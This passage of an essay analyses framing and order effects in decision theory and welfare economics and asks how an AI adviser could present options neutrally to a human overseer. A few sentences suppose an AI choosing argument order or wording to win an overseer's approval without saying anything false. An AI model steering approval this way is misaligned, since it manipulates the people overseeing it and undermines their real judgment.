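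If a person resolves any conflict by dropping the oldest claim, the order still matters, but the advantage passes to whatever comes last. Take the first four claims about national service. If the person starts with crime, the conflict appears when they reach the last claim, that freedom to decide would rule out compulsory service. They drop the claim that service reduces crime, and the other three entail that service is not justifiable. If they start with freedom, they drop the claim about freedom and conclude that service is justifiable. These verdicts are the opposite of those in the table. Dropping a different claim might give a different result, and logic alone does not determine which one to drop.

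Alternatively, people might weigh principles instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. Suppose the minister gives the certain programme 5 points for avoiding the risk that no one is saved, and gives the gamble 4 points for not condemning anyone to certain death. The certain programme then wins by 5 to 4, whichever reason the minister considers first. This removes the path dependence as long as the weights stay fixed and the minister counts every reason before deciding.

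However, the frame may change the weights. In *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), framing an option adds a bonus to its perceived value, like the bonus for defaults in Salant and Rubinstein's model. If the "die" wording adds 2 points to the gamble, the gamble wins by 6 to 5. This can happen whenever the options are close enough in value for the bonus to outweigh the difference, even if the person's principles are consistent. On this model, then, anyone facing a close decision is vulnerable to framing, whereas on Gold and List's account only people with conflicting principles are.

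Weighing also fails to remove order effects if people adjust their opinion after each consideration instead of adding everything up at the end. *The commutativity of evidence* makes this argument about people who revise their beliefs when equally competent people disagree with them. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a claim and moves halfway towards the opinion of each person they meet. If they meet someone who is 90% confident and then someone who is 10% confident, they move to 70% and then to 40%. If they meet the same people in the opposite order, they move to 30% and then to 60%.

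### Why an ideal Bayesian is different

An ideal Bayesian, who revises their beliefs according to the rules of probability, reaches the same beliefs from a fixed body of evidence whatever order it arrives in. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) expresses this as ω|p|q = ω|q|p, where ω stands for the person's starting probabilities and ω|p for their probabilities after learning p. To update, a Bayesian multiplies the probability of each possibility by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The order of the evidence doesn't matter because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

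A person can be biased even if the way they revise their beliefs does not depend on how they divide up the information they receive. In *Divisible Updating*, Cripps describes all such ways of revising beliefs. They are all variants of Bayesian updating, but some overreact or underreact to new information.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly assumes that reasonable beliefs do not depend on the order of the evidence. He imagines a dogmatist who dismisses any evidence against what they already believe as misleading. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist sides with whichever one they consulted first, perhaps because that person's office was closer to home. Kelly regards this as clearly unreasonable. The dogmatist reasons much like someone who follows the modus ponens rule, so one might conclude that the minister is making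 the same mistake and should weigh the principles as a Bayesian weighs evidence.

But conflicting principles differ from conflicting evidence. A person can accept both that one expert said yes and that another said no, then work out how far each report supports the answer. The first four claims about national service, however, cannot all be true. Their probabilities therefore cannot add up to more than 3, and nobody with coherent beliefs can be more than 75% confident in every one of them. This means an ideal Bayesian could not start out with the dispositions in List's example. The result about order assumes coherent starting probabilities. The person in List's example still has to make their views coherent, and Bayes' rule does not determine which claim they should trust less.

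A person could treat how plausible each principle seems as evidence about which one is correct. But they would then have to decide how reliable those impressions are, and the experiments with philosophers suggest that the impressions can vary with the order of the cases.

Even with ordinary evidence, it is hard to make sure that people who read the same arguments in different orders end up with the same evidence. Kelly observes that people are better at finding fallacies in arguments whose conclusions they reject. The first argument someone reads may influence their opinion, which affects how hard they look for flaws in the next one. Two readers who start with different arguments can therefore notice different flaws, which leaves them with slightly different evidence.

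### When the context changes what people notice

Framing effects can occur without a sequence of steps. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) propose that a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, but only some of these properties influence their choice in a given context. These are the motivationally salient properties, M(K), where K is the context. The person has a fixed ranking of bundles and chooses the option whose salient properties rank highest.

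In one of their examples, a dinner guest likes large pieces of fruit but cares most about not rudely taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, the guest takes an apple. If the basket also contains a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes the guest forget about politeness and take the banana. The guest ranks bundles of properties the same way on both occasions, but politeness is no longer salient on the second.

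Dietrich and List think that framing typically influences preferences the way the smell of chocolate does, without providing a reason. In other cases, the context does provide one. For example, a guest might take a banana when there are two but leave the last one. This is not a framing effect, because the guest has a reason to choose differently: only taking the last banana is impolite.

The theory allows the minister in the disease problem to switch without being inconsistent. The "saved" wording might make it salient whether a programme is sure to save anyone, and the "die" wording whether anyone is sure to die. The minister can rank a sure rescue above a possible failure to save anyone, and also rank a chance of no deaths above certain deaths. These rankings don't contradict each other, because they compare different bundles. If all the properties were salient at once, the minister would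 have to compare the full bundles and might have a definite preference between them. In that case, unlike in List's example, drawing attention to everything would solve the problem. But the minister may have no ranking of the full bundles, and it may be impossible to make every property salient at once.

It is also hard to tell which properties are salient. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea because they prefer the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, treating the cup's colour as the salient property would predict the choice just as well. Dietrich and List suggest choosing between such explanations partly by asking people what they care about. But they expect people to be better at reporting which properties they care about than at recognising what made those properties salient. An overseer who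 says that the wording did not influence them may therefore be wrong.

### Which questions need a neutral presentation?

If people reason as Gold and List describe, order alone can reverse a person's verdict on a question only if their views on it are implicitly inconsistent, so neutrality is a problem only for such questions. Suppose the minister had to choose between saving 300 people for certain and saving 200 for certain. Neither of the minister's two principles distinguishes between these programmes, and the obvious further principle, that it is better to save more people, favours the first whether the briefing is worded in terms of survivors or deaths. It therefore does not matter where the adviser starts.

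Order can still affect whether a consistent person reaches a verdict at all, which List calls weak path dependence. Imagine a minister who accepts "do not risk saving no one" but not the principle about certain death. If an adviser asks which programme is better before the minister has thought of the first principle, the minister has no answer. If the adviser asks afterwards, the minister approves the certain programme. An AI that treated a lack of approval as a refusal would act differently in the two cases, even though the minister's views never conflicted.

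When the overseer is a group, its verdicts can depend on the order in which it votes, even if each member is consistent. List describes a government of three people who all oppose higher taxes. One wants to spend more on education and health, another on education and defence, and the third on health and defence. They agree that increasing all three budgets would require higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the increase, approve more money for education and health, and must then reject more money for defence, although two of the three support it. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three budgets and must accept a tax rise that none of them wants. List proves that no method of combining the members' opinions on each claim can always prevent this if it treats the members equally and settles every question.

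Implicit inconsistencies can also be hard to detect. People can easily check whether they accept both a claim and its negation, but to find an implicit inconsistency they have to work out what different combinations of their views entail. An AI adviser that was good at this could warn an overseer that their answer to a question would depend on the order of the arguments. It could also choose the order that led to a particular answer, without saying anything false or changing any of the overseer's initial dispositions.

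## Is it a mistake to respond to framing?

How an adviser should handle framing depends on whether responding to it is a mistake. If it is, a good presentation would prevent the mistake. But if people learn something useful from the wording, or notice a real reason because of it, removing its influence could make their decisions worse.

### Invariance as a requirement of rational choice

Tversky and Kahneman think that framing effects are always mistakes. They rank the main assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard each is to give up. Cancellation, the idea behind the independence axiom, is the easiest, and many theorists dropped it because of cases like Allais's gambles. A few also dropped transitivity, for example to allow for regret. But all of these theorists kept both invariance and dominance, which is the rule against choosing an option that is worse in some circumstances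 and better in none.

The argument for invariance is that describing the same outcomes differently should not change the choice. The minister in the epidemic cares about who lives and who dies, and both briefings describe the same outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman compare changing the frame to looking at two mountains from a different place. The nearer mountain may look taller, but moving doesn't change the height of either one.

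Most people also seem to accept invariance when they notice they have broken it. Respondents to the disease problem wanted their two answers to agree, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually corrected violations of a similar rule. Breaking invariance can also leave people worse off, as it did those who chose the worse pair of gambles because they had not added up the sums.

On this view, a neutral presentation should remove the frame. The visual system does something similar when it automatically corrects for angle and lighting, so that a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. Nothing corrects automatically for the framing of a choice, so Tversky and Kahneman consider doing it deliberately, by converting every version of a problem into one standard form, or canonical representation. For instance, doctors could state all results as survival rates.

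Choosing the standard form is difficult. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by overall mortality, by deaths from all diseases, or by deaths from the disease in question. An outbreak that kills 400 people may look like a disaster when judged by deaths from that disease but barely change overall mortality. Choosing a standard wording raises the same problem. Requiring every briefing to describe survivors would make the minister consistent, as would requiring every briefing to describe deaths, but neither rule shows which programme is better.

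Another way to guarantee invariance is to pick whichever programme saves more people on average, since the wording doesn't change the averages. But both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so they tie under this rule. Kahneman and Tversky see some appeal in the rule where lives are at stake, but consider it clearly inadequate for financial choices, where people can reasonably prefer a sure gain over a gamble that pays more on average.

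Kahneman later came to doubt that people have underlying preferences that are independent of framing. Margin Notes' *Frames and Reality*, a summary of a chapter in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, quotes him: "our preferences are about framed problems". According to *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the economist Charles Plott had argued instead that people have coherent preferences but may need experience and good incentives to discover them.

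Kahneman's best example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked students whether a tax reduction for having children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. They said no. Schelling then described the tax differently, with families with children paying the standard rate and childless families paying a surcharge, and asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. The students again said no. But the reduction and the surcharge are the same amount of money, the difference between what a family pays with and without children. The students' first answer implies that this difference should be at least as large for the poor as for the rich, and their second implies that it should be smaller, so the two answers are inconsistent. The students wanted to favour the poor, which gave them an immediate answer to each question but no view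 about how tax should depend on having children.

If Kahneman is right, the students' answers still conflict, so invariance rules out holding both. But removing the frame would not reveal what they really wanted. They would have to form a new preference, and whatever helped them form it would influence the result.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

The case for invariance assumes that the two descriptions mean the same thing to the listener. *Framing effects and rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, argues that this is often false. A patient who hears that a treatment has a 20% mortality rate learns the number and also that the doctor chose to talk about mortality. If doctors tend to do this when mortality is unusually high, the patient has a reason to be more worried than if the doctor had mentioned an 80% survival rate.

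A speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener relevant information, which Sher and McKenzie call information leakage. They would require people to respond identically only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice. When black came up three times, participants could truthfully report either three black results or three white ones. Of those whose die had one black side, 83% reported the black results, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to report the colour whose count was higher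 than they would have expected.

A listener can use this to infer which die the speaker has. Suppose the listener knows it is one of these dice, thinks each equally likely, and hears that black came up three times out of six. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has only one black side is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had reported three white results, the probability would be 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a rational listener would draw different conclusions from them.

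Real listeners seem to make such inferences without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to put down the one that had started full. In another experiment, people describing a research team to a supervisor were much more likely to give its success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the rate was the same. A manager who gives more money to a team described by its success rate may therefore be responding to an implicit recommendation. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same explanation for the beef labels, where "25% fat" implies that ground beef usually has less fat.

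This is a good defence of people who respond to descriptions of a single percentage, at least when they don't know what is normal. It less clearly covers the disease problem. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie told people how many would live and how many would die under each programme, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described that programme in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half of advisers preferred the certain programme, hearing one describe it as saving lives would raise the probability that this adviser preferred it from 50% to about 63%.

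That hint is fairly weak and may not apply to the original experiment. Most of Sher and McKenzie's participants described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, whereas Tversky and Kahneman used the same terms for both programmes in each version. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage is important in such problems, and their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* calls it an open question. Leakage also cannot explain why people remain torn after reading both versions, because they then have all the information that either wording carries.

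On this view, a neutral presentation should disclose who chose the wording and how. If the law required doctors to report survival rates for every treatment, a patient could infer nothing from a doctor's use of one, since the doctor had to use it. Choosing the wording at random would have the same effect, provided the patient knew it was random. A standard wording can therefore stop information from leaking even if it was chosen arbitrarily.

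When an adviser is free to choose the wording, a listener can rely on what it suggests only as far as the adviser is honest. Sher and McKenzie found that participants asked to persuade a listener to choose the certain programme were more likely to pick the "saved" wording than participants asked to argue for the gamble. A listener who assumed that the wording reflected the speaker's sincere opinion would have been wrong. An overseer who made the same assumption about an AI adviser would also be wrong if the AI picked whichever wording was most likely to win approval. Knowing that the AI wrote the briefing would do little to protect the overseer unless they also knew what the AI was trying to achieve.

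### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

The descriptions in the disease problem may also differ in literal meaning. In *Do framing effects reveal irrational choices?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", just as "I have $20 for a taxi" can mean "I have at least $20".

This would make both popular choices sensible. If at least 200 people will be saved, the certain programme saves at least as many as the gamble's average of 200, and might save more. If at least 400 people will die, the certain programme saves at most 200 and might save fewer. So a person who wanted to save as many lives as possible could choose the certain programme in the first case and the gamble in the second without inconsistency.

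Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when the problem specified "exactly" 200 and 400 but appeared when it specified "at least". Most people he asked said they had understood the standard wording to mean "at least". But Simmons and Nelson added the word "exactly" in 2013 and still found the effect, and Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that it persisted without the ambiguity.

A related problem is that one standard version mentions only the survivors of the certain programme and the other only its deaths. DeKay and Dou (2024) compared 81 pairings of descriptions, including some that mentioned both. The mismatch accounted for part of the framing effect, but a considerable effect remained. Misreading therefore probably explains only some of the answers to the disease problem. An adviser can easily address this misreading by writing that exactly 200 people will live and exactly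 400 will die, although one of the two numbers still has to come first.

### Can it be rational to hold conflicting evaluations?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects invariance for a different reason. In the cases he discusses in *Rational framing effects* (2022), people respond to the frame even though they know that both descriptions refer to the same outcome. They do not infer anything from a speaker's choice of words, because they often supply the descriptions themselves.

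His main example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play leads the Greek fleet against Troy. The goddess Artemis has stilled the wind, and the ships cannot sail unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

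A person in this position prefers F₁(o) to A and A to F₂(o), where F₁ and F₂ are ways of framing a single outcome o. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would be cyclical if the person ranked bare outcomes, because o would then rank both above and below A. He replies that people always think of an outcome under some description, so they rank framed outcomes, and the ranking F₁(o), A, F₂(o) contains no cycle.

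This shows that such preferences are possible, but not that they are reasonable. Bermúdez argues that they can be reasonable because a rational person facing a complex decision should be sensitive to all the reasons that bear on it, and some reasons are very hard to see under some descriptions. Agamemnon would miss what was terrible about sacrificing his daughter if he thought only about obeying the goddess, and he would miss what he owed the fleet if he thought only about his daughter. Someone who takes both descriptions seriously may well respond to each, and on Bermúdez's view the resulting preferences "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them".

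Deliberate reframing can also be useful. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez describes, children could have a small treat immediately or wait for a larger one. The experimenters encouraged some to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds", and these children waited 13 minutes on average. Those who thought of them as "yummy and chewy" waited 5 minutes. An adult may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, but may also prefer resisting temptation to having the drink. Bermúdez thinks that this person can rationally hold out by thinking of abstaining as resisting temptation.

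In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, one of 27 commentaries published alongside the paper, Lau argues that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only when all else is equal. A person who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea when the coffee is watery and expensive. Similarly, Agamemnon can generally prefer letting people down to murdering his daughter, and obeying the goddess to letting people down. Neither preference settles what he should do when obeying the goddess requires the murder. He then has to take everything into account, and his conclusion need not depend on how the options are described.

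Lau makes a similar objection to the example of temptation. If resisting a drink is valuable because it builds character, it had that value before the drinker described it that way. The drinker had underestimated the option, and the new description helped correct the error. Lau also challenges Bermúdez's claim that reasons depend on frames. If all reasons do, then whether a decision is rational presumably depends on the frame too, and there may be no objective answer.

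These objections seem right about decisions, because Agamemnon must either sacrifice Iphigenia or not, however the act is described. Quasi-cyclical preferences therefore leave him without an answer. His reactions needn't be foolish, though, because he may have good reasons on both sides and no settled preference between them. Two other commentaries explore this possibility, which they call incomplete preferences.

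Bermúdez does not extend his defence to the typical laboratory experiment. He thinks people in those experiments usually fail to see that the options are equivalent, and give up their conflicting preferences when someone points it out. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that he concedes too much, because even some of the classic reversals may reflect genuine moral reasons. The minister's principles against risking total failure and against consigning people to certain death could be such reasons. The minister would still have to decide how much each of them matters.

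On Bermúdez's view, every presentation has a frame and a single frame hides reasons, so a neutral presentation should supply many. He describes how people who disagree about restrictions on gun ownership might use them. Each person first notices that they have been thinking of the issue as "gun control" or "gun safety". They then imagine seeing it the other way, try to keep both descriptions in mind, and work out what reasons each one reveals. *Framing*, a chapter on policy analysis, likewise treats reconstructing and comparing frames as part of deliberation, which no mechanical procedure can replace.

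Kahneman and Tversky use several frames to test a preference and treat a reversal as a warning, while Bermúdez thinks a reversal may be the correct response to a hard case. Lau could accept a briefing that presents several frames as a way to make sure the reader overlooks nothing. The disagreement matters when an overseer has read the whole briefing and still feels pulled both ways. Lau would expect them to keep working towards one verdict, whereas Bermúdez would allow that they might have no mistake left to correct.

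Anyone who supplies many frames also has to choose which ones to include. Bermúdez mentions four stories people tell about an oil pipeline, concerning energy independence, jobs and fuel prices, the dispossession of Native Americans, and damage to the environment. Each story covers different consequences of building the pipeline, and a complete list of consequences would include them all. Much of the benefit of supplying such frames comes from the relevant facts they add, which an advocate of invariance would also want. Frames in the strict sense, like "saved" and "die", differ only in wording and add no consequences to the list, so the case for including several of them depends on whether they help people appreciate the consequences already listed.

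### Attitudes towards descriptions

Some philosophers and linguists have tried to explain how a person can coherently have different attitudes to equivalent descriptions. In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün build a formal model in which the content of a claim consists of its topic and the situations in which it would be true. A person actively believes a claim only if it is true in every situation they consider possible and they have its topic in mind. The two descriptions of the certain programme are true in the same situations, but one is about survival and the other about death, so a person can actively believe the first without the second.

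The model is attractive because nobody could think of every equivalent of everything they believe. Someone who knows that a jar contains 91 sweets may not be thinking that it contains 7 times 13. An obvious objection is that this limitation does not justify responding to framing. A logic can represent someone whose attitude changes with the topic without implying that their attitude should change. The model also concerns beliefs, so it does not settle which programme a minister who has both topics in mind should choose.

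Ordinary evaluative language provides a better argument that people can react differently to equivalent descriptions without making a mistake. In *Goodness*, Geurts imagines a plane crash in which 200 of the 600 passengers survive. "It's good that 200 people survived" and "It's good that 400 people died" evaluate the same fact, but the first sounds humane, while the second sounds monstrous and seems to contradict it. Geurts's explanation is that the first implies that more survivors would have been better, while the second implies that more deaths would have been better.

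This also explains why a person can say, without contradiction, that it is good that 200 people survived and bad that 400 died. Both statements imply that it is better for more people to live. The same outcome looks good compared with nobody surviving and bad compared with nobody dying. The contrast disappears when both descriptions are on the same side of a comparison. "It's good that more than 200 people survived" and "It's good that fewer than 400 people died" seem to mean the same thing.

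The minister can therefore be glad about the 200 and grieve for the 400 without being inconsistent. But the minister has to choose between the certain programme and the gamble, and these reactions do not compare the two. Suppose an AI asked the minister whether it would be good to save 200 people, and took "yes" as approval of the programme. It would have learned only that the minister prefers the programme to saving nobody. To avoid this mistake and present the options neutrally, the AI would have to state what each option is being compared with. It would also have to record the minister's approval together with the description and alternatives the minister was given.

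## What can be concluded when choices change with the presentation?

An AI may be able to learn something from the minister's recorded approvals even if they conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a method for judging whether a policy makes someone better off if their choices change with the circumstances. The method is to follow the person's choices where they agree and draw no conclusion where they conflict.

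### Why start from choices?

Economists usually count x as better than y for a person who would choose x over y. When someone sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, Bernheim (2008) argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, choices alone cannot identify a true preference behind them. Suppose a person can share a prize equally with a partner or keep it all, and shares it to avoid feeling guilty. They might be happier if someone else imposed the unequal split, because they would get the money without the guilt. But no choice would reveal this, because choosing to have the split imposed would make them responsible for it, and they might refuse in order to avoid the same guilt.

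Bernheim and Rangel therefore define "better" directly in terms of choice. Choice can still be a poor guide to happiness, as it is in the example. Salant and Rubinstein regard choice and well-being as separate in principle, and think that equating them requires a strong assumption. The definition is easier to defend for an AI that follows approval, because its task is to do what the overseer would approve of, whether or not that makes the overseer happy.

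### Separating the options from the conditions

A generalised choice situation, (A, d), combines a set of options A with an ancillary condition d, such as a wording or a default. C(A, d) is the set of options the person would be willing to choose in that situation. It works like the earlier c(A, f), except that it can contain several options, which allows for ties. The welfare-relevant domain contains the situations whose choices count as evidence, and anyone who uses the method has to decide which situations to include.

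They also have to decide what belongs in A and what belongs in d. We could always describe the options so finely that no choices conflicted. For example, we could treat "the certain programme, described as saving lives" and "the certain programme, described as letting people die" as different options. The minister's choices would then be consistent, but each option would occur in only one situation, so we could infer nothing from the choices about any other situation.

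Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the decision on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so a planner who must give someone a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which they would choose. But the time at which the person chooses would change, because the planner would now be choosing. By this test, the wording of the minister's briefing is an ancillary condition, because if an AI picked the programme, the same people would live or die whatever the minister had read. Hunger, by contrast, belongs in the description of the options because it affects what a meal is like for the person who eats it, whoever orders it.

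### The unambiguous choice relation

An option x stands in the unambiguous choice relation P* to an option y when the person never chooses y while x is available. In symbols,

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(A, d) for every admitted (A, d) such that A contains both x and y.

This doesn't require the person always to choose x, since they may prefer some third option to both.

Suppose the minister has three options: the certain programme (x), the gamble (y) and no programme (z). The minister ranks them x, y, z under the "saved" wording (Frame 1) and y, x, z under the "die" wording (Frame 2). Also suppose the AI finds another accurate wording (Frame 3), under which the minister ranks them z, y, x. The table lists what the minister would choose from each pair.

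| Options available | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | y |
| x and z | x | x | z |
| y and z | y | y | z |

If we admit only Frames 1 and 2, both programmes rank above having no programme, because the minister never chooses z when either is available. P* does not rank x against y, because the minister chooses x under one frame and y under the other. The AI could conclude that the minister wants a programme, but not which one.

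If we admit only Frames 1 and 3, P* ranks nothing, because the two frames put the options in opposite orders. For every pair, there is a presentation that favours each option. This is the economic form of the worry that every presentation favours some verdict. But frames can favour different verdicts without leaving P* empty, as Frames 1 and 2 do, because they still agree about z.

P* therefore shows where a presentation can be neutral, in the sense that changing the frame does not change the choice. When x P* y, a straight choice between x and y has the same result under every admitted frame, so an adviser may use any of them. With Frames 1 and 2, either wording is neutral on whether to have a programme but not on which one. A decision can also stay the same across frames when the full ranking does not. If the minister ranked the certain programme first under every frame, and only the order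 of the other two options varied, the minister would choose the certain programme whichever frame the AI used in the briefing.

### Why improvements never lead in a circle

A ranking with a cycle would be useless as a guide, because a planner could replace z with y, y with x and x with z, and count each change as an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles if the domain includes at least one situation for every finite set of options and the person chooses something in every situation.

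To show that P* has no cycles, suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x. By the first assumption, the domain includes a situation in which exactly x, y and z are available. The person can't choose y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available, so they choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

This holds however erratic the person is, as one of their examples shows. Someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. These choices alone would make P* cyclic, but the first assumption requires us to ask what the person would also choose from all three options. Suppose they would choose a. Then a P* b and b P* c, but P* does not rank a against c, because the person has chosen each while the other was available.

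The example also shows that P* need not be transitive, which matters for anyone who proposes changes one at a time. An adviser could move the person from c to b and then to a, and each step would be an unambiguous improvement. Yet the person would have kept c if offered a direct choice between a and c. Avoiding cycles therefore does not prevent a series of approved changes from leading someone to an outcome they would have rejected in a direct choice. P* is transitive if the person has a consistent ranking under each frame and can face every set of options under every frame.

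### The most discerning criterion that never overrules choice

A criterion overrules a choice if, in some admitted situation, it ranks another available option above the one the person would choose. By definition, P* never overrules a choice. A criterion that ranked nothing wouldn't either, so Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* makes every comparison that any criterion can make without overruling a choice.

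Suppose a rival criterion Q ranks x above y and P* does not. Since x P* y is false, in at least one admitted situation x is available and the person is willing to choose y. Using Q means overruling that choice. Using any criterion that makes a ranking P* does not make therefore means rejecting at least one choice that we have admitted as evidence.

This is a strong argument for P* if we trust every admitted choice equally. But if the minister picks the gamble under one unusual wording and the certain programme under a hundred others, ranking the certain programme higher would overrule only one choice, and some people would consider that reasonable. The theorem shows that such a ranking overrules a choice, but it cannot show that doing so is unreasonable.

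P* can also fail to rule out an option that the person would never pick from the full set. When offered all three options under Frame 1 or Frame 3, the minister would take the certain programme or no programme, but never the gamble. P* still ranks nothing above the gamble, because the minister would choose it over x under Frame 3 and over z under Frame 1. Bernheim and Rangel defend this kind of result with a story about jam. A shopper picks strawberry over any other single flavour, and over buying nothing, but buys nothing when faced with thirty flavours. Buying nothing may be the best option in the larger choice, because the shopper chose it, or strawberry may be, because the shopper picks it whenever the choice is simple enough to think about. The choices alone do not settle which is best, so P* leaves both open.

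### What the list of possible choices leaves out

Salant and Rubinstein independently developed a similar relation for a different purpose. They wanted to know when a person affected by frames would look like someone with an ordinary ranking to an observer who could not see the frames. In their relation, x ranks above y if the person chooses x from the pair {x, y} under every frame. It depends only on choices from pairs, so it can rank options that P* leaves unranked. It can also contain a cycle, as it would in the example with a, b and c.

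Cycles cannot occur if each frame leads the person to choose according to some ranking. Salant and Rubinstein call such a person's behaviour a salient consideration function, because the frame makes one consideration salient. Their relation predicts exactly which options the person might choose from any set only if a further condition holds. If one frame leads the person to choose x from set A and another leads them to choose x from set B, some frame must lead them to choose x from A and B combined.

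They describe someone who fails this condition by choosing the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. With three options, this person has the same pair of opposite rankings as the minister under Frames 1 and 3. No ranking could predict this person's choices, because the middle option can be chosen over either of the others alone but never when all three are available.

Their main warning is that a list of what someone might choose can leave out most of what we know about them. In one of their models, a person multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and picks the option with the highest result. If one option has a value of 10 and another a value of 1, the person picks the second only if it has more than ten times as many advertisements. Enough advertising can make either option win, so P* does not rank them, just as it would not rank two options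 of equal value. An observer who recorded how much advertising it took to change each choice could tell these cases apart.

A ranking that holds in every frame may also reflect more than preferences. In another model, a person can consider only some of the options, starting with the most noticeable, and picks their favourite among those. As the number they can consider varies, this ranking places a above b only when the person both prefers a and notices it first, so preference and prominence play identical roles. If the person always prefers b but notices a first, this ranking does not order the two.

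### Each frame as a voter with a veto

P* is easier to understand when choices are consistent within each frame. Suppose that under each condition d the person chooses whatever has the highest value on some scale u_d, and that every set of options can occur under every condition. Bernheim and Rangel show that, in this case,

x P* y if and only if u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every admitted d.

If x has a higher value than y under every condition, the person never chooses y while x is available. Conversely, if they never choose y while x is available, they choose x from the pair {x, y} under every condition, so x has the higher value in each.

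Under P*, each frame is like a voter, and x ranks above y only if the vote is unanimous. Economists call this the Pareto criterion when the voters are different people. A single frame that favours y can block the ranking even if ninety-nine others favour x. The strength of a frame's effect and how often people encounter it make no difference. These results follow from the definition of P*, so the comparison with voters does not require us to believe that a person contains many selves.

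In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) object that even a ranking that holds under every frame can be misleading if a person's actions produce the frame. Their examples include addiction and aspirations that adapt to what people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a drug is worth 3 to someone who is not addicted and 1 to someone who is, while abstaining is worth 2 and 0. Taking the drug is worth more in either state, so P* ranks it higher. But people who take it become addicted and end up with 1, less than the 2 they would have had by abstaining.

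The example assumes that we can compare someone's satisfaction when addicted with their satisfaction when not. If we can, the example is a good objection to treating addiction as a frame. One could reply that addiction is a consequence of taking the drug, and so belongs in the description of the options. The same reply would apply to a briefing that permanently changed what the minister cared about. The objection is weaker when the frames are two wordings of the same statistic, provided their influence ends with the decision.

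### How much can unanimity settle?

If a single conflicting frame can block a ranking, P* may leave so much undecided that it is of little use. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2008) examines what happens when a whole society relies on unanimity across frames. An allocation of goods is Pareto optimal if no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Mandler counts someone as better off with x than with y if they sometimes choose x and not y, and never the reverse. This condition is slightly easier to satisfy than P*, so it gives unanimity a better chance of finding improvements.

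One of Mandler's examples is the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up, where the frame is what a person already has. Two neighbours, for example, might each own some firewood. In the standard theory, each has a single value for one more log, and at an optimum these values are equal, say $7. If one neighbour's value rises to $7.50, both would gain from a sale at $7.25. But the neighbours might instead each pay at most $5 for a log and refuse to sell one for less than $10. If one neighbour's figures then rise by 50 cents, to $5.50 and $10.50, there is still no price at which both would trade, so the original allocation remains optimal.

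Mandler shows that when people's frames disagree about the relative value of every good, the set of optimal allocations is typically much larger than in the standard theory. With I people and L goods, the standard set normally has dimension I − 1. With frames, the dimension can rise to L(I − 1), the same as that of the set of all possible allocations. For two people and two goods, the optimal allocations then form a region with an area instead of a curve. Almost every small change from an optimal allocation leads to another optimal allocation, so the optimality criterion cannot guide small changes in policy. A small amount of pollution, a textbook reason for government intervention, would typically not justify a response.

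Bernheim and Rangel reply that a region with an area can still be very narrow. They prove that as framing effects shrink towards zero, P* approaches the ordinary ranking and the set of optima approaches the ordinary set. If the neighbours would buy a log at $6.99 and sell at $7.01, very little would remain undecided. But in the published version of the paper, Mandler (2014) finds that even slight disagreement between frames can make every allocation optimal.

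These results are compatible, because the closer two options are in value, the smaller the framing effect needed to change the choice between them. Suppose one neighbour always values a log at $7.00 and the other at $7.10. Without framing effects, the first would keep selling logs to the second. If framing can move each value up or down by 10 cents, the first may insist on $7.10 while the second will pay only $7.00, so no price makes a sale an unambiguous improvement for both. Framing effects may therefore leave an overseer's close decisions completely undecided without changing the easy ones. If the overseer is a committee, still fewer decisions are settled, because every member has to agree under every frame.

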